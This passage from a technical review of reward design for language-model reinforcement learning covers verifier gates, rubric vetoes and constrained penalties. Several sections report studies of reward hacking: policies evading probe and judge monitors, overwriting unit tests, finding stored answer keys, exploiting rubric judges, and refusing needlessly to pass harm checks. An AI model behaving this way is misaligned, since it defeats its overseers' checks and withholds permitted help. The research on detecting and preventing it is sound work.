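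A larger bonus, anything above 0.38, would also have put the plain correct answer ahead of the wrong one. Calibrated rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bonus of 1 puts every passing response ahead of every failing one. Raw reward-model scores have no upper limit, so no fixed bonus can guarantee this for them.

Even with a bonus of 1, the weighted sum ranks the failures by their reward-model scores. If all four responses were wrong, it would train the policy towards the most persuasive one, while the gate would give all four the same reward. Setting a floor removes this difference. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out banking tasks, starts with a score between 0 and 1, subtracts 1 for each mandatory requirement the agent fails, and replaces any negative result with zero. The paper notes that this gives the same result as a gate.

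A gate doesn't guarantee that every passing response becomes more probable. A correct answer that scored 3 points below its baseline would get a reward of 0.05. If the average reward were 0.31, as in the example, training would still make that answer less probable.

### Three optimisers

Xu and colleagues tested three ways of using the gated rewards to update the policy. Calibrated-Regularized Policy Gradient (CRPG) works as in the last column of the table, but also shrinks the reward of responses that drift too far from the reference policy. Constrained Online DPO (CODPO) adapts Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Calibrated-Regularized Reward Ranking Finetuning (CRRAFT) picks one good response per prompt and trains the policy to imitate it.

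| Optimiser | What it learns from | If every response to a prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| CRPG | All responses, each weighted by its reward minus the batch average | Makes them all less probable |
| CODPO | The highest-scoring pass, paired with the lowest-scoring failure | Skips the prompt |
| CRRAFT | The highest-scoring pass, weighted by its calibrated reward | Imitates the baseline response if it passes every check, otherwise skips the prompt |

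CRPG subtracts the average reward of the whole batch, so when every response to a prompt fails, their zero rewards are still below the average as long as some response to another prompt passed. GRPO subtracts the average for the same prompt, which would also be zero, so it would learn nothing from those responses. CRPG's update discourages the failures but gives the policy no example of what to write instead.

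When several responses fail the check, CODPO rejects the one with the lowest score. In the example, it would pair the clear correct answer with the refusal, the lower-scoring of the two failures. That step would not directly correct the persuasive wrong answer, even though the reward model overrates it most. If no response to a prompt fails, CODPO rejects the lowest-scoring response.

CRRAFT does not train on responses that fail a check, which may waste useful information. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, a later Meta paper that shares six authors with CGPO, trained models to check and revise their own mathematics solutions. A script set the rewards by comparing the answers with reference answers. Their default optimiser was RAFT, which CRRAFT builds on, but they got better results with one that trained on every response, right or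 wrong. That version also rewarded each solution and each self-check separately, so training on failures may not explain the whole gain.

### The judges in the CGPO experiment

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.0 70B on worked examples, then with DPO for 3,000 steps. They then trained this warm-up model with reinforcement learning for 600 steps on five tasks: general conversation, following precise instructions, mathematics and code, writing replies that users like, and handling harmful requests. One reward model for helpfulness covered the first three tasks, and the other two each had their own.

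The main judges differed a good deal in how much they knew that the reward model didn't.

| Judge | How it reaches a verdict | Outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A script compares the final answer with the correct one | Reference answer |
| Code | A script runs the program | Unit tests |
| Instructions | A script checks requirements such as the number of paragraphs | A list of the exact requirements |
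| Factuality | Llama 3 70B compares the response with the correct answer | Reference answer |
| False refusal | A Llama 3 8B model trained for the purpose detects refusals | None |
| Safety | Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, looks for violations | Written guidelines |

The factuality judge worked only on two sets of prompts with known answers, so most general conversation had no factual check.

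The way Xu and colleagues selected the instruction prompts also reduced the number of cases where every response fails. They had a model write 30,000 prompts, got responses from two Llama models, and kept the 11,668 prompts for which some responses passed and others failed.

For comparison, they trained the same warm-up model for the same number of steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. This baseline used a single reward model, trained on all the preference data, for every prompt, and it had no judges.

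### What CGPO improved

The next table shows the results in percent. AlpacaEval-2 and Arena-Hard measure the quality of chat responses, and IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python programming problems. Xu and colleagues ran these two benchmarks with zero and four worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Warm-up | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
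|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 | 13.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.8 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| IFEval | 75 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| MATH | 44 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| GSM8K | 88 | 91 | 93 | 92 | 90 |
| HumanEval, no examples | 15 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| MBPP, no examples | 51 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 | 51 |
| MBPP, four examples | 57 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 55 |
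| Unsafe responses | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Needless refusals | 16 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

The paper's abstract is an unreliable guide to these results because it combines figures from different optimisers. The 12.5% gain over PPO on Arena-Hard comes from CRRAFT, but the 5% gain on HumanEval, about eight of the 164 problems, comes from CRPG with four examples. The abstract also gives a 7.4% gain on AlpacaEval-2, but the table shows gains of 18.4 points for CRRAFT and 1.1 for CRPG.

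Xu and colleagues write that CRPG and CRRAFT beat PPO on every benchmark, but their table doesn't quite support this. PPO beat CRRAFT on MBPP with four examples, and by 81% to 72% on a measure of how much users would like the replies. The improvements in mathematics were only 1 to 2 points, even though the judge had the correct answers to the training problems.

### What collapsed under PPO

PPO's score on HumanEval without examples fell to 0.6%, or one problem in 164, while CRPG scored 76%. Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's collapse to severe reward hacking, which the judges prevented in CRPG.

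But the policy trained with PPO could still write correct code. With four examples in the prompt, it solved 66% of HumanEval problems, only 4 points less than before reinforcement learning, and its score on MBPP rose from 57% to 62%.

The form of the model's answers is a more likely explanation. Four worked examples in the prompt show what a finished answer should look like, while a prompt without examples leaves the form open. The model had a similar gap between the two prompts before it was trained with any reward model. After training on worked examples alone, it solved 9% of HumanEval without examples in the prompt and 62% with them.

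The code judge directly trained the policy to follow format instructions. It extracts the program from a marked block in the response, so it rejects correct programs in the wrong format. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these are false rejections, but suggest they may teach the policy to follow instructions better. PPO's reward model did not require a particular format.

The collapse could still be exploitation if the reward model gave high scores to responses that contained no usable program. It would also matter to users, who rarely include four worked examples in a request. But the scores don't show whether the programs were missing, badly formatted or wrong.

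The paper's examples of reward hacking don't settle this, because they show how the reward model scores pairs of responses, not what the PPO policy generated. They do show why the reward model was not enough on its own. In a mathematics problem with the answer −15, it gave 4.75 to a solution that ended in 15 and 4.59 to the correct one.

In a programming problem that asked whether a number is a perfect cube, the reward model gave 1.8 to a hard-coded list of supposed cubes, with 2,163 in place of 13³ = 2,197. It gave 0.96 to a short function that Xu and colleagues label as high quality. That function is also wrong, because it takes the integer square root instead of the cube root and would therefore reject 27. The people who chose the example apparently missed this mistake, but unit tests that included 27 and 2,197 would have caught the errors in both programs.

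### What the judges contributed

To isolate the judges' effect, Xu and colleagues ran CRPG again without the judges and changed nothing else. Comparing CRPG with PPO couldn't isolate it, because CRPG also had separate reward models, calibrated rewards and settings chosen for each task. Without the judges, CRPG's scores on coding without examples declined after about 180 steps, much as PPO's had. Scores on MATH, GSM8K and coding with four examples still rose, but by less than with the judges.

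This is the best evidence in the paper that the judges mattered, but it doesn't show that the gate mattered, because removing the judges also removed the reference answers and unit tests. Simply adding the same verdicts to the reward model's score might also have prevented the decline. Testing this would require a run with the same judges and a weighted sum in place of the gate.

Other work comes closer to that comparison. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a policy that had learned to collect rewards for certain behaviours while its answers got worse. The hacking stopped once those rewards depended on correctness, and the paper advises developers to add a gate before they adjust the weights. Similarly, in the GDPO experiments, a length reward led to higher accuracy when the policy earned it only for correct answers. In both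 cases, the gate changed how the reward combined its parts but added no new source of information about correctness.

The judges also did not prevent every decline in scores. Xu and colleagues started another CGPO run from a model that had already had 14,000 steps of DPO. This run began with higher scores, but its helpfulness, mathematics and four-example coding scores fell markedly late in training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the long DPO training had left the policy less able to explore.

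### Safety and the convergence theorem

CRPG reduced needless refusals from 16% to 4% but raised unsafe responses from 3% to 5%. CODPO did the opposite, reducing unsafe responses to 1% and raising needless refusals to 24%. All three optimisers used the same judges, so having a gate for each failure didn't determine how the policy would balance the two.

One possible reason is that the false-refusal judge, by penalising refusals of harmless requests, also made the policy more willing to answer harmful ones. The test also used a separate classifier to count unsafe responses, on prompts that people had written to provoke them, so a policy could satisfy Llama Guard 2 during training and still do worse.

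This may seem to conflict with the paper's convergence theorem, which states that under CRPG the probability of a violation shrinks as training goes on:

$$\Pr[(s,a)\notin\Sigma] \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\text{poly}(t)}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the number of updates and $\text{poly}(t)$ is a polynomial in $t$. The expected gated reward approaches its highest achievable value at a similar rate. The theorem assumes that the best policy for the gated reward passes every check with probability 1, and that a few conditions the paper calls mild also hold. The final version of CRPG adds a penalty for drift to the update, and the theorem does not cover that version.

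In practice, the judges' verdicts determine which responses belong to $\Sigma$, so the theorem concerns the responses that the judges reject on the training prompts. If the factuality judge accepts a false statement, training treats it as permitted, and a policy that repeats it could satisfy the theorem perfectly.

### Gates in later rewards

Later papers often count a less reliable score only when a response passes a more reliable check. *ReCode* (2025) trains models to write programs and uses a neural reward model to score their reasoning. The reasoning score counts only if the program passes its tests, because otherwise a policy could raise its reward with better-looking reasoning without improving its code.

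Rubrics have the same weakness when the score is a weighted sum of criteria. A response that misses the one essential criterion can still score 90% by meeting nine others of equal weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation and limits it by grouping related criteria, so that a response gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. The final score is still a weighted average of the groups, so a response can still make up for failing one group by passing others.

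*CARE* (2026) uses a stricter rule, a full veto. This method revises rubrics during training and is different from the rule of the same name for combining judges' scores. It adds criteria aimed at particular kinds of reward hacking and multiplies the rubric score by the verdict on each one, so a response that fails any of them gets a reward of zero. The paper describes this as making hacking unprofitable, but that can only apply to kinds of hacking that the criteria detect.

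*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses rubrics that mark some criteria as essential and score each one from 0 to 1. A response receives no reward if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score between 0.5 and 1, so one partly satisfied essential criterion is acceptable. Repetition loops and mixed languages also reduce the reward to zero.

For scores that can be negative, the gate needs a different form. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses

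$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

where $z$ is the preference reward for an image and $v$ is 1 if any check detects a known exploit and 0 otherwise. An exploit turns a reward of 1.2 into 0, while a reward of −0.5 stays at −0.5. Setting every flagged image to zero would have improved the second one. Passing the checks earns nothing in itself, which is meant to avoid creating a new target to exploit. A model can still gain from an exploit that the checks miss, however, because the image then keeps its full reward.

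The reward model can also act as the check. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes how a company trained its own language model, reports that rewarding only compliance with verifiable instructions led to responses that met the formal requirements but were otherwise poor. The developers added a penalty for responses whose reward-model score fell below a threshold. The best threshold was set separately for each prompt, as the average score of eight responses from a much larger model. Much like CGPO's baseline response, this threshold adjusts for the fact that some prompts get higher scores than others.

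### Hard and soft gates

A hard gate turns a small difference in score into a large difference in reward. If a response must score at least 0.65 to keep its reward, one that scores 0.66 keeps all of it and one that scores 0.64 gets none. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) argues against hard gates when the underlying score is continuous. To keep responses short without making them worse, it multiplies the task reward by a factor that depends on length.

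When the task reward is either 0 or 1, multiplying has the same effect as a gate, because a wrong answer gets zero at any length. But with a reward model's continuous scores, versions that applied the length adjustment only above a threshold performed worse than multiplication, and their responses became too short. The paper attributes this to unstable training under hard gates.

This isn't direct evidence against CGPO. CGPO also multiplies a continuous score by a verdict of 0 or 1, and for mathematics and code the verdict comes from a test with a definite result. The objection applies more to its language-model judges, because a slight change in a judge's probabilities can remove a response's whole reward. Multiplying by the judge's probability of a pass instead would smooth the reward, but a high reward-model score could then make up for a doubtful verdict.

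### When every response fails

A gate provides no guidance on difficult prompts if the policy almost never passes. If each response has a 30% chance of passing, all eight responses in a group fail about 6% of the time. If the chance is 5%, all eight fail about 66% of the time. Such a group provides no training signal for GRPO, and each additional check makes these groups more common.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, keep the verifier's verdict but let a reward model rank the responses on each side of it. They first rescale the reward model's scores among responses with the same verdict, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest is approximately 1. If $u$ is the rescaled score, the reward is

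$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the response fails} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, failing responses score between −0.1 and 0.1 and passing ones between 0.9 and 1.1. Every passing response scores higher than every failing one as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1. Simply blending the two signals had made training unstable.

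On mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 66.3 after training with this reward, compared with 57.1 with the verifier alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. Some of the gain may come from correct answers that the verifier rejected, since the rule-based checkers in the study missed between 32% and 90% of correct answers to such problems.

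The method brings back some of the risk that a gate removes. When every response fails, the reward model alone determines which wrong answers become more probable. A small $\alpha$ limits the reward model's influence only if the algorithm preserves the size of the differences in reward. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in an all-fail group it would produce the same advantages whether $\alpha$ was 0.1 or 1.

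*VeriGate* (2026) uses its reward model more sparingly. It uses only the verifier's rewards, except on problems where the verifier doesn't distinguish between responses. On those, it uses a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. A policy can therefore exploit the process reward model only on those problems, but they could be the majority on a hard task.

A developer can also make the policy pass more often before adding the gate. *What Broke & Why* recommends training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems. Its own gate worked because it used F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer, so enough responses scored above zero for the policy to learn.

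## How the checks themselves fail

Every check in a gate is an evaluator that wrongly accepts some responses and wrongly rejects others. Suppose two checks each pass 20% of bad responses, and a response has to pass both. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of bad responses get through. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.4, 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 10.4%, get through. The second check then catches about half of the bad responses the first one missed, compared with four-fifths when the mistakes are independent.

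More checks also mean more false rejections. Five independent checks that each reject 5% of good responses together reject 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of them. The figure is lower if the checks tend to reject the same good responses. A developer can reduce it by running each check only where it's relevant, as *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* does with its vetoes.

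A correlation of 0.4 between the errors of two safety checks is realistic. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns only the probability that a statement about a response is true. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev passed 30 with high confidence. Of those 30, the open safety classifier Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 and another, WildGuard, missed 16. Llama-Guard-3 would have missed only about 3 if its errors were independent of Jev's. The formula for two correlated checks gives a correlation (φ) of about 0.45 between Llama-Guard-3's errors and Jev's.

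### What training does to the remaining errors

Suppose 40% of a policy's responses are good and the gate passes all of them. The other 60% are bad, and the gate passes 10.4% of those, or about 6% of all responses. If training eliminates the rejected responses and scales up the accepted ones in proportion, the share of bad responses falls from 60% to 13.5%. The gate accepts all the bad responses that remain, so it can't improve the policy further.

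The outcome can be worse because accepted responses needn't grow in proportion. On a prompt the policy can rarely solve, most of the reward may come from an exploit it can easily repeat.

Lee and colleagues trained policies with Jev's probability as the reward. The amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, clearly in seven, but in most runs it made up a growing share of the remaining harm. When they replaced the probability with a pass-or-fail verdict, as a hard gate would, the amount rose in both runs. Two runs are little evidence against hard verdicts, and another model, Qwen3Guard, identified the harmful responses. People also labelled a sample of responses from late in training and found ten harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed. Even leading language models caught at most one of the ten, so a stronger second judge would have added little.

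### Monitors that the policy learned to evade

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied monitors, which are checks specifically for reward hacking, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on three tasks with known loopholes and repeated each experiment ten times.

| Task | What earns reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
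| Programming problems | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Overwriting the tests |
| Medical questions | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess | Agreeing with the patient |
| Short biographies | Number of facts, share of them that are true, and overall quality | Inventing facts |

Most experiments used the programming problems, where every run without a monitor learned to hack. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. Another was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model acting as a judge, which read only the response. Both had thresholds that flagged about 5% of acceptable responses in a validation set.

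In the standard version, a flagged response lost 3 points, so a hack that the monitor caught earned 0.5, the same as a wrong answer that compiled. A gate would have had much the same effect. Most runs still learned to hack with either monitor.

When the probe was the check, the policy first wrote the kinds of hacks that the probe already misclassified. Later its activations shifted, so the probe gave the same text a lower hacking score than it would have from the original model's activations. When the judge was the check, the policy explained or justified more of its hacks, and the share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. Each of these text features correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, with coefficients no larger than 0.12, so no single feature explains the evasion.

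Validation accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how accurate a judge would remain during training. Four language-model judges started with similar accuracy, but the more capable ones lost less of it. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems legitimately, compared with 12.7% for those trained with the Qwen judge. Letting the judge reason before judging helped the Qwen model but hurt GLM 5.1.

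The evasion also worked on judges that were not used in training. In three runs against the Qwen judge, its accuracy on the policy's responses fell by 43%, and the accuracy of the three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. Requiring all four judges to accept a response would therefore have helped much less than would be expected from their accuracy before training.

### Why random errors do less damage

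Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels for the responses. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors don't favour any kind of response, so the policy can't learn to produce responses that cause them.

The rewards on the programming task show why it matters whether a monitor misses hacks at random. An undetected hack scores 3.5 points. If the monitor randomly misses 10% of hacks, hacking averages 0.8 points. That is less than the average of about 1.25 for an honest attempt, assuming honest attempts succeed 35% of the time and the monitor wrongly penalises one in ten. But a real monitor with the same miss rate may miss the same kind of hack every time, and a policy that writes only that kind gets the full 3.5.

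A weak monitor is still insufficient when its errors are random. At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 points for a hack and 0.65 for an honest attempt, so hacking scores higher even though the policy can't evade the monitor.

### Penalising flagged responses or leaving them out

A stronger penalty suppressed hacking more effectively, but it also increased the training pressure to evade the monitor. In the most extreme setting, the penalty had twice the usual weight and grew with the probe's score. In 40% of those runs, the policy ended up giving almost only wrong answers while its activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score.

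Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which leaves flagged responses out of training. One of CGPO's optimisers does the same with responses that fail a check. Screening keeps the policy from learning from a flagged hack, but the policy isn't trained to avoid the monitor's signal either. Screening with the probe prevented the shift in activations, although policies still exploited the mistakes that the probe had made from the start. Screening with the judge brought no benefit.

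A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs worked better than the original. When the researchers repeated those runs with the new probe, hacking did not emerge and the activations didn't shift. In runs with a different order of training data, the new probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the original probe. The policy was learning to evade the new probe even though the hacking rate was low.

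Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor, probably because honest answers earned reward more often. The share of unmonitored runs that learned to hack fell from 100% to 60% when the policy could solve about half the problems at the start rather than a fifth.

For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues used easier problems and lower thresholds, along with either a more capable judge or a probe with screening. On medical questions, both versions reduced the rate of agreeing with wrong guesses by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. On biographies, the judge version reduced hacking by 86 points and the probe version by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the examples in its training data but caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged. All these results come from one small model that didn't write out its reasoning, and the researchers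 knew each loophole in advance.

### Exploiting a list of criteria

A judge that applies a rubric still has to decide whether a response meets each criterion. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave such a judge a known bias and observed how policies discovered it. They added 0.5 to the rubric score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, then trained Qwen3-4B on instructions (VerInstruct) or health questions (HealthBench).

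In six of eight combinations, the policy adopted the feature while the rubric score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The table shows when this began. The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
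| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that often accompanied good answers spread early, possibly because training that reinforced good answers reinforced them too. A judge's bias towards such a feature may therefore cause trouble sooner than a bias towards something odd, though six runs are too few to establish this. A policy trained with the self-praise bonus finished at 36.1 on HealthBench, below both the 42.8 scored before training and the 47.4 reached without any bonus.

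A policy can exploit a judge's ordinary mistakes, even if no bias has been added to the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked the criteria that the training judge marked as newly met by the policy. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge on medical questions, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these judgements early in training and 65% at the end. When the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

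Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it covered a related but different point. A panel of such judges would probably share many of these errors.

A more accurate judge also can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, and less than 9% was on criteria that depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three reference models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

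*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made the target less predictable by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. On science questions, a stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when every step used all the criteria.

### Vetoes within a rubric

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured how much damage a weighted sum of rubric criteria does in training. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested the policy on two sets of criteria. One set was similar to the training rubrics, and physicians wrote the other to assess whether an answer made the right decision for the patient. A language model applied both sets.

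| Reward during training | Physicians' criteria | Criteria like those in training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, all required within a group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| The same, with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| The same, but one group for everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |

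A failure clause names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss, but every trained policy did worse on the physicians' criteria than the original model. Partial credit worked about as well as requiring everything in a group, so strictness doesn't seem to be why grouping helped. When everything was in a single group, all the responses to about two-thirds of prompts got identical rewards, so those prompts gave GRPO no training signal.

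A veto based on a mistaken criterion can remove the whole reward from a good response. In *CARE*, which adds vetoes to rubrics during training, the judge compares each suspected hack with a good reference response before adding a veto. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of its decisions, and the policy scored 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of following instructions, compared with 80.8 when the same criteria were averaged into the score. Without the reference, reviewers agreed with 67.1% of the decisions and the policy scored 77.4, below the 81.2 it reached with a fixed rubric and no vetoes.

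### Passing a check by doing less

A model can easily pass a check for harm by refusing to answer, because a refusal contains nothing harmful. Yao, Wang and colleagues (*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A larger model from the same family judged the results.

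Under this reward, the judge classed 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's outputs as reward hacking, which included needless refusals. The rate rose to 48.1% when the training data included ambiguous cases. The 32-billion-parameter model had a lower rate, 18.3%, but the judge still preferred the model from before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons.

Adding a comparison with reference answers reduced the reward for needless refusals. It lowered the hacking rate to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest. The largest model's answers got worse in only 26.4% of comparisons.

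When there are no reference answers, a developer can pair a check for harm with a check for refusal. Lee and colleagues rewarded policies for not refusing harmless requests. One version also rewarded helpfulness, because an answer can be useless without being a refusal. The refusal check needs its own testing. GPT-4o-mini was right on only 27% to 37% of the refusal examples where Jev was uncertain, so the researchers didn't send it those cases.

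Having both checks doesn't guarantee a good balance, as CGPO's results on refusals showed. Policies can also learn to refuse even when training includes no safety check, as Yue and Vance's policies did under strict judges.

### Where a script can replace a judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) recommends giving deterministic checks the final say because they apply fixed rules, so persuasive writing rarely affects their results. The paper describes systems, mostly for reviewing contracts, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt to raise its score. This search doesn't change the models' weights, but it can still exploit an evaluator's mistakes.

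In Wahi's design, a script's rejection of a change is final, even if the judge approved it. The system then keeps a change only if the measured pass rate on training cases doesn't fall. The judge handles questions that a script can't answer, such as whether a new instruction is a general rule or just hard-codes a test case.

Wahi's examples also show how scripts fail. In an early version, the optimising model replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer contained ratings, so the evaluation script silently filled in 3 out of 5 for every rating. The average error against the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 happened to be close to the average rating, so the system adopted the placeholder. Treating unreadable output as a failure would have prevented this.

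Another script checked the passage an agent had extracted from a contract against a reference passage, and required the two to share at least half of their combined words. It rejected correct extractions that left out standard wording. In a third case, a corrupted label led the optimising model to delete correct compliance rules. The paper is a field report on small test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so it shows that these failures happen but not how common they are.

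Exact checks also need protection from the system they assess. Some of Wahi's agents found stored answer keys and passed every test, although their true pass rate was 68%. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, the policy's code could also change its own tests. Running the tests where the code can't alter them removes that loophole, whereas a monitor has to recognise every attempt to use it.

A deterministic check can also be worse than no check if it measures the wrong thing. Yao and colleagues added a script that searched answers for keywords as a sign that they used evidence from the image. The smallest model's hacking rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7%, and with ambiguous cases in the training data it rose from 30.6% to 36.7%. The script gave the same credit for mentioning an object as for describing it correctly, which is harder. On questions about charts, using a vision-language model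 to check whether the evidence matched the image reduced hacking.

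## Limiting average violations with adjustable penalties

A gate applies to each response separately, but a developer can instead limit how often, or how badly, the policy breaks a rule on average. Each response gets a cost, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Training then aims to maximise average reward while keeping average cost at or below a limit $d$. With the 0-or-1 cost, a limit of 0.10 allows violations in up to 10% of responses.

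### How the penalty changes during training

If $J_R(\pi)$ is the policy's average reward and $J_C(\pi)$ its average cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The usual approach, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, replaces the limit with a penalty weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

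$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[\,J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\,\big]$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, $J_C - d$ is positive, so increasing $\lambda$ can make the total arbitrarily low. If a policy is within the limit, the total is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals $J_R$. The policy that maximises this lowest total is therefore the one with the highest reward among those within the limit.

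Training alternates between two updates. First, the policy learns from the reward $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the response's cost, using any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Then $\lambda$ moves in the direction that lowers the total. The derivative of the total with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C - d)$, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

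The maximum stops the penalty from becoming a bonus for violations. The table shows three updates with a limit of 0.10, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda$ starting at 0.

| Update | Measured violation rate | Rate minus limit | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | +0.20 | +0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.15 | +0.05 | +0.025 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.025 | 0.100 |

After the third update, each violation still reduces the policy's reward by 0.1, although the violation rate is only half the limit. $\lambda$ stops changing when the rate equals the limit, or when $\lambda$ is 0 and the rate is below the limit. If violations otherwise raise the reward, the violation rate will therefore tend to settle near the 10% limit rather than fall to zero.

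To set a fixed penalty effectively, a developer would have to know in advance how much reward a violation brings. If it brings 0.3, any smaller penalty still leaves a net gain. With the adjustable penalty, a violation rate stuck at 0.30 would raise $\lambda$ by 0.1 at each update, so $\lambda$ would reach 0.3 after three updates.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this method with GRPO and gives each constraint its own limit and multiplier. Normalising reward and cost separately within each group, as GDPO does with its rewards, would change the size of the penalty from prompt to prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation of the costs triples the penalty if one response in eight has a cost of 1 (a standard deviation of 0.33), but only doubles it if half of them do (0.5).

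### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used an adjustable penalty to make Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, both more helpful and less harmful. Annotators marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech or financial crime. They also ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other more often on these separate rankings (69.0% and 66.5%) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

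The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness data trained a cost model $C$. For a pair in which $y_1$ is the more harmful response, the cost model's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

where $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the model to rank responses by harm. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the score a fixed zero point that a limit can refer to. When the researchers used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

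Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but found this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost. The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. Their update works on the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(J_C - d)$$

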